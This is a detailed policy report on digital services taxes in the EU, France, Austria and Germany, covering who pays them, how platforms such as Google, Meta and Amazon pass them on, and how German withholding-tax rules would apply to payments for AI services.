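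Austria, which was chairing the talks, failed to win agreement on a compromise text at the finance ministers' meeting on 4 December 2018. France and Germany then presented a last-minute proposal to tax only advertising, as Meijburg's *ECOFIN discusses new French-German proposal for an EU Digital Services Tax* (2018) recounts. The rate would stay at 3%. In a joint declaration quoted by Transfer Pricing News, the two countries urged the other governments to adopt the tax "without delay and in any case before March 2019 at the latest".

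The change would have removed marketplaces such as Airbnb and most of Amazon's business from the tax, leaving Google and Facebook as the main taxpayers. Advertising would have brought in only 17% of the original revenue according to the Commission's estimate from market forecasts, but almost 70% according to its estimate from company accounts.

Romania took over the Council presidency in January 2019 and turned the proposal into a full legal text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive on the common system of a digital advertising tax* (2019). The tax would have started in 2022 and ended when new OECD rules took effect, or at the end of 2025 at the latest. To stop companies from relabeling their income, the text also covered data sales connected to targeted advertising. For the same reason, it required companies to show that any online advertising revenue they left out came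 from untargeted advertisements.

Narrowing the tax raised new objections and left the old ones in place. Several governments objected that other data sales would go untaxed, and some wanted lower thresholds because the tax now covered so little. Governments also disagreed about the starting date. Most importantly, the opponents rejected any separate European tax on digital revenue, so taxing fewer services gave them little reason to change their minds.

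On 12 March 2019 the finance ministers set aside the revenue tax. According to the Council of the European Union, they would seek a worldwide solution at the OECD by 2020 and continue to examine the digital presence rule, and they could return to the revenue tax if the OECD made no progress. By then, according to Reuters' *EU ditches digital tax plan, to work for global reform* (2019), France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom were already introducing their own taxes. The Commission had therefore failed to prevent the patchwork of national taxes it had warned about.

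### The digital levy planned for 2021

The Commission tried again after EU leaders agreed in July 2020 to borrow up to €750 billion for recovery from the pandemic. To help repay the debt, the leaders asked the Commission to propose a digital levy as an own resource, a source of revenue for the EU budget. In early 2021 the Commission consulted the public on three versions: an addition to corporate tax for companies with certain digital activities, a tax on revenue from those activities, and a tax on digital transactions between businesses. It planned to publish a proposal that summer. But in July 2021 the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the outline of an OECD agreement, and the United States pressed the EU to drop the levy. The Commission put the levy on hold within days and did not bring it back after 136 countries approved the OECD plan in October. That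 December it proposed that member states instead pay the EU an amount equal to 15% of the company profits they would be able to tax under Amount A, a part of the OECD plan. Amount A has never taken effect.

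## Digital taxes in force in France and Austria

France and Austria introduced their own digital taxes without the rest of the EU. France passed a digital services tax in July 2019 that closely resembles the Commission's failed proposal, and Austria has taxed online advertising since January 2020. Both taxes were still in force in late 2026, and their revenue is growing, but the largest platforms now add most or all of the tax to their customers' bills.

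### How the French tax works

France charges 3% on revenue from certain digital services. LégiFiscal, a French tax news site, lists the main ones as targeted online advertising, the sale of data for advertising, and platforms that put users in touch with each other. According to RegFollower, a group owes the tax if its revenue from these services exceeds €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. The carmaker with an online marketplace for used cars would owe nothing in France, because its car sales don't count toward the €750 million.

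Companies calculate the French part of their revenue from the share of their users who are in France, usually using IP addresses to locate them. On a marketplace, a transaction counts as French if either the buyer or the seller is in France, according to the Tax Foundation. If a platform handles 100 million bookings a year and 10 million of them involve a guest or a host in France, 10% of its worldwide fees count as French. A booking between a guest in France and a host in Spain counts in full, whereas the Commission would have counted half. A second country with the same rule would tax the same fee again.

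The French tax raised about €700 million in 2024, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Tax Derided by Trump Is Backed by French Court* (2025) gave a forecast of €774 million for 2025, and another amendment cites a forecast of €881 million for 2026. At the 3% rate, €881 million corresponds to about €29 billion of taxed revenue.

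### Votes on a higher rate and the constitutional ruling

The lower house has twice voted to raise the rate, but it was still 3% in 2026. Members approved 5% during the debate on the 2025 budget, according to a later amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, but the increase never became law. In October 2025 they voted for 6% and a worldwide threshold of €2 billion in the 2026 budget. In November they rejected the whole revenue part of that budget, so the Senate started again from the government's text, which left the tax unchanged. The Sénat's *Projet de loi de finances pour 2026* (2025) lists ten further amendments on the tax for the debate of 29 November.

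Some members of the Assemblée nationale wanted a much higher rate. Masséglia (2025), in *Amendement n° I-CF22*, proposed 15%, but the amendment lapsed in committee. A later proposal would have applied 15% only to the largest groups, from March 2026, and its sponsors cited the worsening budget deficit. At the median profit margin that the Commission's officials had found, a 15% tax would take all of a large digital company's profit unless it raised its prices. Green members proposed a more modest 5%, with a lower French threshold of €5.5 million, to help pay for cybersecurity. Like Wildberger's retraining plan, their proposal tied a digital tax to a cost that they linked to technology.

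On 12 September 2025 the Constitutional Council, which decides whether French laws comply with the constitution, rejected a challenge to the tax. Digital Classifieds France, a classified-advertising company, had argued that the tax broke the principle of equality, and lawyers for Airbnb had also contested it. KPMG's *France* (2025) reports that the Council upheld the thresholds for whole corporate groups and the rule for determining the French share of revenue.

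The Council rejected several common objections to digital taxes. Burg reports in *Constitutional Court in France Validates Digital Services Tax* that it accepted the share of users in France as a fair measure, even though companies may create part of a service's value elsewhere. It did not consider a flat 3% rate excessive. It also allowed companies to be charged both the digital tax and corporate tax, because the first applies to revenue and the second to profit. The ruling interprets the French constitution, so German legislators could use its arguments, but it would not protect a German tax from legal challenge.

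### Austria's tax on online advertising

Austria taxes online advertising at 5% but does not tax marketplaces or data sales. It took the rate from an older tax on newspaper, television and poster advertising, which had never applied online. A company owes the new tax if its group has revenue of at least €750 million worldwide and €25 million from online advertising in Austria. An advertisement counts as Austrian when it appears on a device with an Austrian IP address and its content and design are aimed at least partly at users in Austria.

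In Austria, intermediaries pay only on their margin. An advertising network that passes €70 of every €100 to a newspaper pays 5% of the remaining €30, or €1.50. Under the Commission's draft it would pay €3, even though the draft's rate is lower.

medianet's *iab austria fordert breitere Debatte über Medien- und Standortpolitik* (2026) puts the tax's revenue for 2025 at about €137 million, a figure from iab austria, the Austrian online advertising association. That is about €15 per inhabitant, compared with around €11 in France on the 2025 forecast. The higher rate explains the difference, since at 3% Austria would have collected about €9 per inhabitant. At the French and Austrian levels, Germany would collect between €0.9 billion and €1.25 billion a year.

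Austria's digital advertising market has kept growing under the tax, from €1.94 billion in 2021 to €3.24 billion in 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The 5% charge clearly did not drive advertisers away, though the market might have grown faster without it. The tax did little for Austrian media. Domestic publishers and marketers earned €266 million in 2025, about a tenth of what international platforms did.

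Austria has not reformed the tax, although its advertising association wants the government to reserve the revenue for innovation, media literacy and similar purposes. The political argument in 2026 was about a separate levy on streaming services. The Social Democrats pressed for it, while their two coalition partners objected to the draft (Temel, *Koalitionskrach um Streamingabgabe*, 2026). In October, Heute's *Nach Paketsteuer könnte nächste Extragebühr kommen* (2026) reported continuing demands for the levy as many companies were passing a new parcel tax on to their customers.

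### Taxes in other countries

Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom introduced their taxes at around the same time, and all three have kept them despite American tariff threats.

| Country | Rate | Domestic threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3% | none since 2025, previously €5.5 million | In force since January 2020 |
| Spain | 3% | €3 million | In force since January 2021 |
| United Kingdom | 2% | £25 million | In force since April 2020 |
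| Poland | 3% proposed | about €6 million proposed | Government plan, intended for 2027 |
| Canada | 3% | C$20 million | Repealed in March 2026 |

These taxes raise little revenue compared with the attention they receive. Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025) report in *Navigating the Amazon* that in 2022 they brought in roughly 0.1% of total tax revenue in the four largest European countries that had them.

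### Which companies pay

In France, large American groups pay most of the digital tax. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* names Criteo, an advertising technology company, as one of the few French firms that pay. In Austria, 65 companies owed the tax in 2025, and large international platforms paid 98% of it. The remaining 2% corresponds to only about €55 million of taxed revenue, so most of the 65 are probably sister companies in the same few groups, or intermediaries that pay on a small margin. The finance ministry doesn't publish their names, so outsiders can't check whether any company is missing.

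High thresholds cost Austria little. The 65 companies had €2.74 billion in taxed revenue, equal to 85% of the country's digital advertising market.

Companies assess for themselves whether they owe a digital services tax, and the British experience shows that the result is hard to predict from outside. According to a National Audit Office review of the tax's first year, cited by Langenmayr and Muddasani, the authorities had initially expected 20 groups to pay, but 11 of those concluded that they owed nothing. Since 18 groups paid in the end, at least nine of them had not been on the original list. This isn't evidence of cheating, because a group may have less covered revenue than its size suggests. Only the group's own accounts show how much of its business falls under the legal definitions, so a tax office that wants to challenge the result has to go through them service by service.

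### What the platforms charge their customers

Google began adding surcharges for advertisements shown in Austria and the United Kingdom in November 2020. According to Google's *Jurisdiction-specific surcharges*, the charge depends on where people see the advertisement, so a German company that advertises to Austrians pays it too. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did not pass the taxes on to advertisers for years. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe's Digital Taxes* (March 2026) reported that Meta would add "location fees" from July 2026.

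The table lists the tax rates from EMARKETER's *Meta passes 'location fees' onto businesses, raising ad costs across Europe*, Meta's fees as reported by Social Media Today, and the rates from Google's *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360*.

| Country | Tax in 2026 | Google's surcharge | Meta's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| France | 3% | 2%, rising to 3% in January 2027 | 3% |
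| Italy | 3% | 2.5%, rising to 3% in January 2027 | 3% |
| Spain | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Türkiye | 5% | 4.5%, falling to 2.25% in January 2027 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Google also lowers its surcharges when a country lowers its tax. Türkiye will halve its tax in January 2027, and Google will halve its surcharge the same day. Google dropped its surcharge for Canada once the Canadian government gave up its tax.

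Google adds a 5% surcharge to advertisements in Austria, so an advertiser who spends €100 receives a bill for €105 before VAT. If the surcharge counts as taxable revenue, Google owes 5% of €105, or €5.25, and the €5 surcharge covers about 95% of the tax.

Adding a surcharge to advertisers' bills doesn't settle who bears the tax, because Google and Meta sell most of their advertising by auction. Suppose an advertiser is willing to pay €100 in total for a certain number of clicks. With a 5% surcharge, the advertiser should bid only about €95. If all advertisers lower their bids this way, they pay the same total as before, and the platform bears the tax because it keeps about €5 less. If many advertisers ignore the surcharge when they bid, or if the platform can show fewer advertisements to keep prices up, the advertisers bear the tax. Researchers would need auction prices from before and after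 the tax to determine who bears it.

Amazon passes the tax on to the independent sellers on its marketplace. When France introduced its tax, the company said "we had no choice but to pass it down to selling partners", according to Tax Notes. The charge is a percentage of Amazon's fees, so it is small relative to the price of the goods. On a €100 item with a €15 commission and €5 for storage and delivery, a 3% charge comes to €0.60.

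Amazon owes no digital services tax on goods it sells itself. ITPro's *Amazon looks set to dodge UK Digital Services Tax* pointed out that this gives the company a price advantage over smaller traders on its website. High thresholds do not protect those traders from the tax, because Amazon passes it on to them. In a reply to Amazon's 2026 notice *Update to digital services fee starting March 20*, one seller complained of paying the charge despite being far too small to owe the British tax directly. Under the same notice, German sellers pay an extra 3% on Amazon's selling fees in its French, Italian and Spanish stores, although Germany has no such tax.

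Apple passed the cost of digital taxes on to app developers. In 2020 it left App Store prices in France, Italy and the United Kingdom unchanged but reduced what developers received, according to iMore's *Apple updating App Store prices to follow changes in tax*. 9to5Mac reported that Apple raised developers' share after the effective Italian tax rate changed in 2021.

Platforms have some choice about whether to pass the taxes on. Meta absorbed them for years, and a Canadian seller told The Logic that other marketplaces had not passed on Canada's tax when Amazon did. That is one company's account, but it fits the idea that a platform with weaker competitors can raise fees more easily.

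### What studies of Amazon found

Langenmayr and Muddasani measured how much of the tax Amazon passed on to its sellers and how much the sellers passed on to shoppers. For the first estimate, they collected the 14 lists of storage and delivery fees that Amazon published between December 2017 and February 2022. They compared fees in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom with those in Germany, which had no such tax. On average, fees rose by 0.5% for every percentage point of tax, so Amazon passed on about half of the tax to its sellers.

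The second step used millions of monthly prices for products that both Amazon and independent sellers offered. The sellers in the study used Amazon's warehouses and paid its fees. The tax applies to those fees but not to Amazon's own sales. If the sellers' prices rose relative to Amazon's prices for the same products in the year after the tax began, the tax was a likely cause.

| Country | Tax | Rise in Amazon's storage and delivery fees | Rise in sellers' prices relative to Amazon's | Price increase per €1 (or £1) of tax |
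|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.08–2.27 |
| Italy | 3% | 1.6%, not statistically significant | 0.8% | 0.16–1.07 |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 1.71–2.71 |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 1.32–2.73 |

Amazon owed roughly €0.23 in tax on a typical product sold in France for about €21.50 including VAT. Shoppers paid between €0.25 and €0.53 more before VAT. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that prices rose by more than the tax because sellers rounded them up to figures such as €19.99, or because Amazon also raised fees it does not publish. In Italy, Amazon may have absorbed much of the tax to attract sellers, since its market share was smaller there.

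The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. A 2% tax can hardly explain a 6.8% rise in British fees, so other costs probably went up at the same time. All four countries began collecting the tax between January 2020 and January 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting online retail, and independent sellers' costs may have risen more than Amazon's. Estimates of the average fee increase also range from 2% to 5%, depending on the statistical method. The revised version, *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026), finds that Amazon raised its fees by roughly the full amount of the tax in most countries, rather than half.

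A check on book prices gives mixed support. French, Spanish and Italian law limits discounts on new books, so sellers there should have had little room to pass the tax on. In Spain, their book prices barely moved relative to Amazon's. But in France they fell by almost 4% relative to Amazon's, which the tax does not explain, and in Italy they rose about as much as the prices of other goods.

An earlier study, *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021), found that sellers absorb more of Amazon's fee increases. It compared products affected by two fee increases with products that were not, and found that shoppers paid about 45% of the extra seller fees. The increases were unrelated to a digital tax, but sellers have little reason to respond differently to an increase caused by one. If Amazon passes on a whole tax and sellers respond as they did in the study, shoppers pay about €0.45 of every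 euro and sellers pay the other €0.55.

That is close to a 2019 forecast for France, cited by the Tax Foundation, in which consumers would bear 55% of the tax, online vendors 40% and the digital companies 5%. So for marketplaces, the evidence contradicts the argument, discussed by EconoFact, that platforms with great market power mostly pay these taxes out of their own profits. In *Foreign Digital Services Taxes Are Bad, but the Alternatives Are Worse*, Michel thinks that owners and customers share the cost, with domestic consumers bearing most of it.

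Amazon's marketplace is unusual, though, because every parcel costs money to store and deliver, which gives Amazon more reason to pass on a tax than a platform that only shows advertisements. Langenmayr and Muddasani cite evidence from Facebook data that corporate taxes affected advertising prices, so advertisers may bear part of a digital services tax too, but the Amazon results don't measure their share.

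## German attempts: withholding tax on online advertising and the platform levy

Germany has no digital tax like those in France and Austria, but German officials have twice tried to collect money from foreign platforms without waiting for the EU. In 2018 and 2019 tax auditors, mainly in Bavaria, argued that existing law required German companies to withhold tax when they paid for advertising on Google or Facebook. The finance ministry rejected this argument in April 2019. In May 2025 the federal commissioner for culture and media, Wolfram Weimer, suggested a levy of about 10% on large platforms, but he still had no draft law in December 2026.

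### The theory behind the withholding tax

Section 49 of the German Income Tax Act lists the income on which Germany taxes people and companies based abroad. As Bitkom (2019) explained during the dispute, services supplied from abroad normally fall outside this list. Payments for the use of a right, or of commercial, technical or scientific know-how, can fall within it, and section 50a can then require the German customer to withhold the tax. For example, a Munich publisher that buys a temporary right to print an American novel withholds tax from the license fee, but not from its payment to an American printer.

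The auditors therefore had to show that advertisers were paying for a right or for know-how, and their reasoning varied. The head of the Munich auditors told the magazine WirtschaftsWoche that companies were paying to use algorithms that gave them a better position on Google. The magazine's account appears in *Bayerische Digitalsteuer* (2019), the federal government's written reply to questions from the liberal FDP. *Quellensteuer auf Onlinewerbung* (2019), a client note from the law firm P+P Pöllath + Partners, described a different version, in which the platform transferred its know-how to the advertiser. Some Bavarian audits treated the fees as payment for advertising rights, according to PwC Deutschland's *Final confirmation* (2019).

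None of this describes online advertising very well. Google runs its algorithm itself and delivers the result, an advertisement on somebody's screen. The advertiser never sees, copies or runs the algorithm, but benefits from it much as a restaurant guest benefits from the chef's recipe without acquiring it. P+P Pöllath + Partners thought the auditors were wrong for this reason and considered the advertising an ordinary service.

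### What it would have cost German advertisers

The tax was 15% of the payment, or 15.825% with the solidarity surcharge, an addition to German income taxes. A company that owed Google €1 million would have sent €158,250 to the tax office and €841,750 to Google. But many foreign platforms had contracts that entitled them to the full price without deductions. For Google to receive the full €1 million, the advertiser would have had to treat the payment as €1,188,000 and pay the extra €188,000 itself. P+P Pöllath + Partners therefore put the effective cost at about 18.8%. The firm warned that companies might also have to add 6.25% of their advertising costs back to their profit when calculating trade tax.

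Applying the tax to past years was more alarming. By the time auditors examined those years, the advertiser would have paid the platform in full and have nothing left to withhold from, but the tax office could hold it liable for the tax it had failed to deduct. An online shop that had spent €2 million a year on advertising during four audited years would have faced a demand for almost €1.3 million. BVDW (2019), an association of digital businesses, urged the finance ministry to consider how applying section 50a retroactively would affect the German digital economy.

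The Munich auditors expected companies to advance the tax and then recover it from Google. Tax advisers doubted this would work, and the federal government knew of no case in which a platform had repaid an advertiser.

Getting the tax refunded would also have been difficult. Germany's tax treaties generally give the provider's home country the right to tax income from advertising services, so the tax was refundable in principle. However, only the foreign provider could apply for a refund or an advance exemption certificate. According to P+P Pöllath + Partners, the authorities often rejected these applications because the provider did not meet strict requirements for real business activity in its home country. The auditors wanted to make Google contribute, but its German customers could have had to pay the tax first, with no way to claim it back themselves even when Germany had no treaty right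 to keep it.

### How the dispute ended

Bavaria's finance ministry had told its tax offices to leave the cases open until the federal government and the states agreed on a position. At a meeting on 12–14 March 2019, in the same week that EU finance ministers set aside the European revenue tax, federal and state officials concluded that advertisers did not have to withhold tax. Bavaria's finance minister, Albert Füracker, announced the result in the press release *FÜRACKER* (2019) and presented it as Bavaria's achievement for German businesses, although auditors in Munich had raised the claims.

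The federal finance ministry confirmed the position in a circular dated 3 April. Platforms receive advertising payments neither for a temporary transfer of rights nor for the use of know-how, according to passages quoted in PwC Deutschland's *Bundesfinanzministerium bestätigt* (2019). The circular applied to all open cases, so it also ended the demands for past years. The amount at stake remains unknown because the federal government had no figures on how many companies had received demands or how much Bavaria had asked for.

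German tax offices have to follow such circulars, but courts do not, and no supreme court had ruled on the question when the ministry decided it. The ministry could also reverse its position, but it would need a better argument than the auditors had, and it would again face the problem of German companies paying the tax.

The FDP had asked whether the ministry was secretly following a rhyme reported by WirtschaftsWoche, "Lieber 15 Prozent von x, als 3 Prozent von nix" ("Better 15 percent of x than 3 percent of nothing"). The 3 percent referred to the stalled European tax, which was bringing in nothing. The federal government answered no, but it saw some connection with the international minimum tax that Germany favored at the time, because that plan would let a country withhold tax if the recipient did not pay adequate tax on the income. This would have been a new rule with its own justification,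 and it would not have required treating an advertisement as a license.

### Whether a payment for AI buys a right or a service

The same distinction decides whether Germany could already collect a withholding tax on payments to foreign AI companies. The most detailed guidance is a 2017 circular from the German finance ministry on software and databases from abroad, *Beschränkte Steuerpflicht und Steuerabzug bei grenzüberschreitender Überlassung von Software und Datenbanken*. A payment counts as a payment for rights only if the customer receives extensive rights to exploit the software economically, such as rights to copy, modify, distribute or publish it. Permission merely to use the software for its intended purpose is not enough. This applies whether the customer downloads the program or uses it on a server abroad.

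The ministry did not change these principles in its circular on software written to order, Bundesfinanzministerium (2022). The 2017 circular does not mention AI, but several of its examples resemble the ways companies buy AI today.

| Use of a foreign AI model | Closest example in the 2017 circular | Tax to withhold? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees use a chatbot in their browsers | Accounting software on a server in India | No |
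| A company sells texts or images it made with the model | A calendar designed with image-editing software | No |
| An app passes the model's answers on to customers | A bank passing on search results from a ratings database | Probably not |
| A German reseller gives customers access to the model and has rights to copy it and make it available | A German distributor of cloud software | Yes |
| A company develops the model further and sells its own version | A subsidiary that develops and sells its parent's software | Yes |

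Most purchases belong in the first two rows. If a German law firm pays a Californian company €30 a month for each employee's chatbot account, it is buying the intended use of a program, together with maintenance, updates and computing power. The ministry treats those extras as services, which are also not taxable in Germany if the provider has no office or agent there. The number of accounts does not matter, as the circular shows with the example of a construction company that has 5,000 copies of a word processor. The rule also excludes private subscriptions, because it applies only if the customer exploits the rights in a German business or similar establishment.

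The know-how argument does not help the tax office much. In one example, an American rating agency gives a German bank access to its market data and credit ratings. The ministry treats the ratings as the results of applying special knowledge, while the agency keeps the knowledge itself. An AI company that answers a question about contract law is in a similar position, since the customer receives an answer but not the means to produce more answers independently.

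Apps built on AI models are harder to classify. Many companies connect their own product to a foreign model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In the ratings example, the bank has to withhold tax if it may give its customers access to the whole database, but not if it may only pass on the results of its searches. A tax-advice app that forwards a question to an American model and displays the answer looks more like the second arrangement. If the contract lets the app's owner offer customers unrestricted use of the model under its own brand, the arrangement looks more like the first. The two apps could look identical to users, so the tax would depend largely on the wording of the contract.

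Customizing a model for internal use would probably not trigger the tax. If a company adapts software to its own operations and doesn't exploit the result commercially, the ministry doesn't treat the payment as one for extensive rights. This exception seems to cover a manufacturer that adapts a rented model to its own repair manuals for its own mechanics, but it does not cover a company that sells the adapted model to other manufacturers. Even then, the tax might not apply, because the circular relies heavily on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

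Some contracts combine services and rights. In one example in the circular, a German company rents storage on American servers and also receives software that it may develop further for its customers, so the tax office has to divide the fee. Suppose a German software company pays an American cloud provider €1 million a year, €700,000 for computing power and €300,000 for a model that it may modify and resell. The German company would withhold tax only on the €300,000, or about €47,500. If the rights make up no more than 10% of the total value, the tax office can ignore them and the company withholds nothing.

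The largest payments the rule could reach are probably those within corporate groups. An American AI company might let its Munich subsidiary copy the model, offer it to the public and sign contracts with German customers. If the subsidiary pays its parent €85 million a year for these rights, German law would require it to withhold about €13.5 million, although tax treaties often reduce such charges to zero. The company could also switch to selling directly to its German customers, who would then be paying for a service.

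Existing German law therefore gives Wildberger little basis for his tax, because most of the AI revenue he wants to tax comes from selling access, which is a service. The Bundestag could add AI services to the list in section 49, but if it collected the tax through section 50a, German companies would have to calculate and withhold it. Those whose contracts guarantee the provider its full price would also have to pay the tax themselves.

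### Weimer's platform levy

Weimer proposed a new levy rather than a new interpretation of existing law. The coalition agreement of spring 2025 committed the government only to examine a levy on online platforms that use media content, with the proceeds to benefit the German media sector, and it set no rate. In May 2025 Weimer told the magazine Stern that he considered a rate of 10% moderate and legitimate. He named Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and argued that such companies profit from German media, culture and infrastructure while paying very little tax. He was also open to voluntary commitments by the platforms.

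Tax campaigners' figures partly support the complaint about low taxes. *While Germany waits, big tech's tax gap grows* (Turki, 2026) cites a calculation by the Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit that puts the effective German tax rate of five large American technology groups, including Alphabet and Meta, at 3.2% for 2025, about a tenth of the normal rate. The calculation presumably counts profits from German customers that the companies report elsewhere. Germany has no right to tax much of that profit under the present rules, so the low rate reflects the rules more than evasion. The British Fair Tax Foundation found that Apple and Microsoft reported around 90% of their EU taxes in Ireland in 2025.

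Weimer called his levy a "Plattform-Soli", after Germany's solidarity surcharge, known as the *Soli*. Its 10% rate would be twice Austria's and more than three times France's. Weimer has not defined the tax base. If it were like Austria's, and online advertising revenue per inhabitant were the same, Germany would collect around €2.5 billion a year. That fits the "billions of euros" that Turki reports as the expected revenue.

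A 10% levy would be a heavy burden for less profitable platforms. At the median profit margin that European Commission officials found in 2018, it would take two-thirds of a platform's profit if the platform paid it alone. But Google and Meta would probably add the levy to their customers' bills, as they do in Austria. German publishers that advertise for subscribers would then pay part of a levy intended to help them.

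It also remains unclear which companies would pay. The coalition agreement's phrase about platforms that use media content fits a search engine or social network that displays news much better than it fits Amazon's marketplace. Read broadly, it could include AI companies whose chatbots summarize newspaper articles, which would make Weimer's levy a partial AI tax. Weimer promised to present a paper on the law's main points in late 2025, as the first step toward a bill. The paper could have settled the question, but Turki reports that Weimer had still not presented it a year later.

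The coalition could not agree on the design. According to Weimer, the SPD wanted a classic digital tax, while the CSU "would rather have nothing at all". The choice between a tax and a levy affects who controls the money. The SPD-led finance ministry would be responsible for a classic tax, and the revenue would normally go into the general budget, where media companies would compete with other claims on it. A levy reserved for the media would suit Weimer better, but it would have to satisfy stricter constitutional rules on charges outside the ordinary budget. Heike Raab, who chairs the SPD's media commission, argued that a digital tax would strengthen diversity and pluralism.

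Fear of the American reaction slowed the German government, as it had slowed the earlier European talks. Weimer could not force a decision because his office is part of the chancellery and is not responsible for tax law.

By early December 2026, no concrete public plan for the German levy remained. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* reports that a spokeswoman for Weimer, asked about the new EU plans for a digital levy, said his office would examine them "ergebnisoffen" (with no fixed outcome in mind). She gave no details of a German levy because talks within the government were still going on, as was the review the coalition had promised a year and a half earlier.

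### The investment duty for streaming services

Weimer got much further with a different charge on digital companies. In May 2026 the cabinet adopted his *Mediendienste-Investitionsverpflichtungs-Gesetz*, a bill requiring streaming services to invest part of their revenue in European films and series. News reports sometimes confuse the two projects. For instance, the Munich Eye's *German Government Proposes Platform Levy and European Acquisition of TikTok* describes a platform levy on major streaming services.

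According to the Bundestag's *Investitionsabgabe für Streamingdienste und TV-Sender* (2026), the duty would apply to streaming services and to private and public television broadcasters with their own video-on-demand service. Rudl's *EU-Kommission legt Weimer Steine in den Weg* (2026) puts the number of affected providers at about eleven. Each would have to invest 8% of its annual net revenue in European audiovisual works, including minimum shares for new productions. The bill also contains rules on returning rights to producers, which would help independent companies.

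A provider with €500 million in covered revenue would have to invest €40 million, whether or not it made a profit. This resembles an 8% revenue tax. But unlike a company paying a tax, the provider would spend the money itself and receive films and series that it could show to subscribers. If it already spent €40 million on suitable productions, the duty might cost it nothing extra.

The amounts are modest. Rudl reports that Germans spent €3.7 billion on home video in 2025, including €218 million on DVDs and other discs. If the rest, which was digital, all counted as covered revenue, 8% of it would be about €280 million a year. Excluding VAT and small providers would lower that figure, while advertising revenue from the broadcasters' services could raise it.

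EU law expressly permits duties of this kind. The directive on audiovisual media services lets a member state require investment even from a provider based in another EU country, as long as the duty is proportionate and does not discriminate. In France, streaming services have had to put at least 20% of their French revenue into European productions since 2021. The European Commission nevertheless objected to the German version in a letter to the government in September 2026. Its main objections concerned the following points:

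- **Purpose.** The Commission suspected that Germany mainly wanted to strengthen its own production industry. Cultural and linguistic diversity can justify restricting the free movement of services within the EU, but economic support for an industry is much harder to defend.
- **Coverage.** It found that the bill did not distinguish well enough between providers, and it was puzzled that the duty apparently left out traditional television channels. It also wanted objective reasons for the exemptions.
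- **Amount.** Germany had pointed to some market studies, but the Commission wanted better evidence for the required sums and assurance that they would not overburden providers.
- **Business freedom.** Providers needed enough room to decide how to invest and how to use the resulting works.

Meeting these objections would require substantial changes, and *EU-Kommission kritisiert deutlich Weimers Streamer-Steuer* (2026) describes the letter as questioning the core of the plan. But the objections do not rule out an investment duty. France requires a share two and a half times as large, so the 8% figure was less of a problem than Germany's justification for it.

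The Bundestag first debated the bill on 24 September, the date announced in Hausding's *Beratung des Mediendienste-Investitionsverpflichtungs-Gesetzes* (2026). On 14 October, the culture and media committee heard eight experts from the film and television industry. The trade union ver.di used the occasion to demand stronger incentives for good working conditions on film sets, according to Menschen Machen Medien's *Streamingdienste brauchen Standards* (2026). The committee then postponed its final consultation. In November, the SPD maintained in its statement *Investitionsverpflichtung* (2026) that the bill was ready to pass.

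### What Wildberger's idea shares with them

| | Withholding on advertising | Platform levy | Streaming duty | Wildberger's AI tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tax foreign platforms under existing law | Support German media | Fund European films and series | Retrain workers |
| Who would pay | German advertisers, on the platform's behalf | Large online platforms | Streaming services and some broadcasters | Companies that profit from AI, not defined |
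| Base and rate | 15.825% of advertising payments | About 10%, base not defined | 8% of annual net revenue | AI revenue, no definition or rate |
| Stage in December 2026 | Rejected in 2019 | Under review | In committee | Long-term option at most |

Wildberger's idea most resembles Weimer's platform levy. Both men argued that companies earning large sums in Germany should contribute more, and both chose a use for the money before deciding exactly what to tax. Neither controls tax policy. Weimer's levy made no progress even though a sentence in the coalition agreement supported it and he had named a rate. Wildberger had no such support in the agreement and named no rate, and he distanced himself from a new tax on the day his interview appeared.

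Like the Munich auditors, Wildberger complained that foreign companies earn money in Germany without paying enough tax there. But he wanted the companies that profit from AI to pay, whereas the auditors demanded payment from the customers. The auditors' failure is still relevant to his proposal because it shows how little Germany can do to tax these companies by reinterpreting the existing Income Tax Act.

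Like Wildberger's proposal, the streaming duty is based on revenue and reserves money for one purpose. It advanced because Weimer could define which companies had to invest and which investments counted, and because an EU directive allowed member states to impose it. No comparable directive specifically allows them to make AI companies pay for retraining. Wildberger could still borrow the method and require AI companies to spend a share of their German revenue on training workers. At the streaming bill's 8% rate, a company with €200 million in German sales would have to spend €16 million. The law would need strict rules on what counted as training, since the cheapest way to comply would be to teach people to use the company's own products.

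## The EU budget levy proposed in November 2026

António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' summits as president of the European Council, proposed the 3% digital levy on 21 November 2026. The proposal is part of a dispute over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. It would replace an unpopular yearly charge on large companies of all kinds that the European Commission proposed in July 2025.

### The Commission's charge on large companies

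Most of the EU's income comes from member states' national budgets. From 2028 the EU must step up repayment of the money it borrowed during the pandemic. The Commission therefore proposed five new revenue sources, known as own resources, alongside a budget of almost €2 trillion. According to Global Redistribution Advocates' *Breaking the Own Resources Deadlock* (2026), the Commission designed the package to raise around €58 billion a year. Four of the new sources drew on emissions trading, the EU's carbon charge on imports, tobacco taxes and electronic waste. The fifth was the Corporate Resource for Europe (CORE), which the Commission expected to raise about €6.8 billion a year.

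CORE was a fixed annual payment that depended only on a company's net turnover, meaning its revenue after discounts and VAT:

| Annual net turnover | Annual payment |
|---|---|
| €100 million to under €250 million | €100,000 |
| €250 million to under €500 million | €250,000 |
| €500 million to under €750 million | €500,000 |
| €750 million or more | €750,000 |

Since no company would pay more than €750,000, at least 9,000 companies would have had to pay for CORE to reach €6.8 billion.

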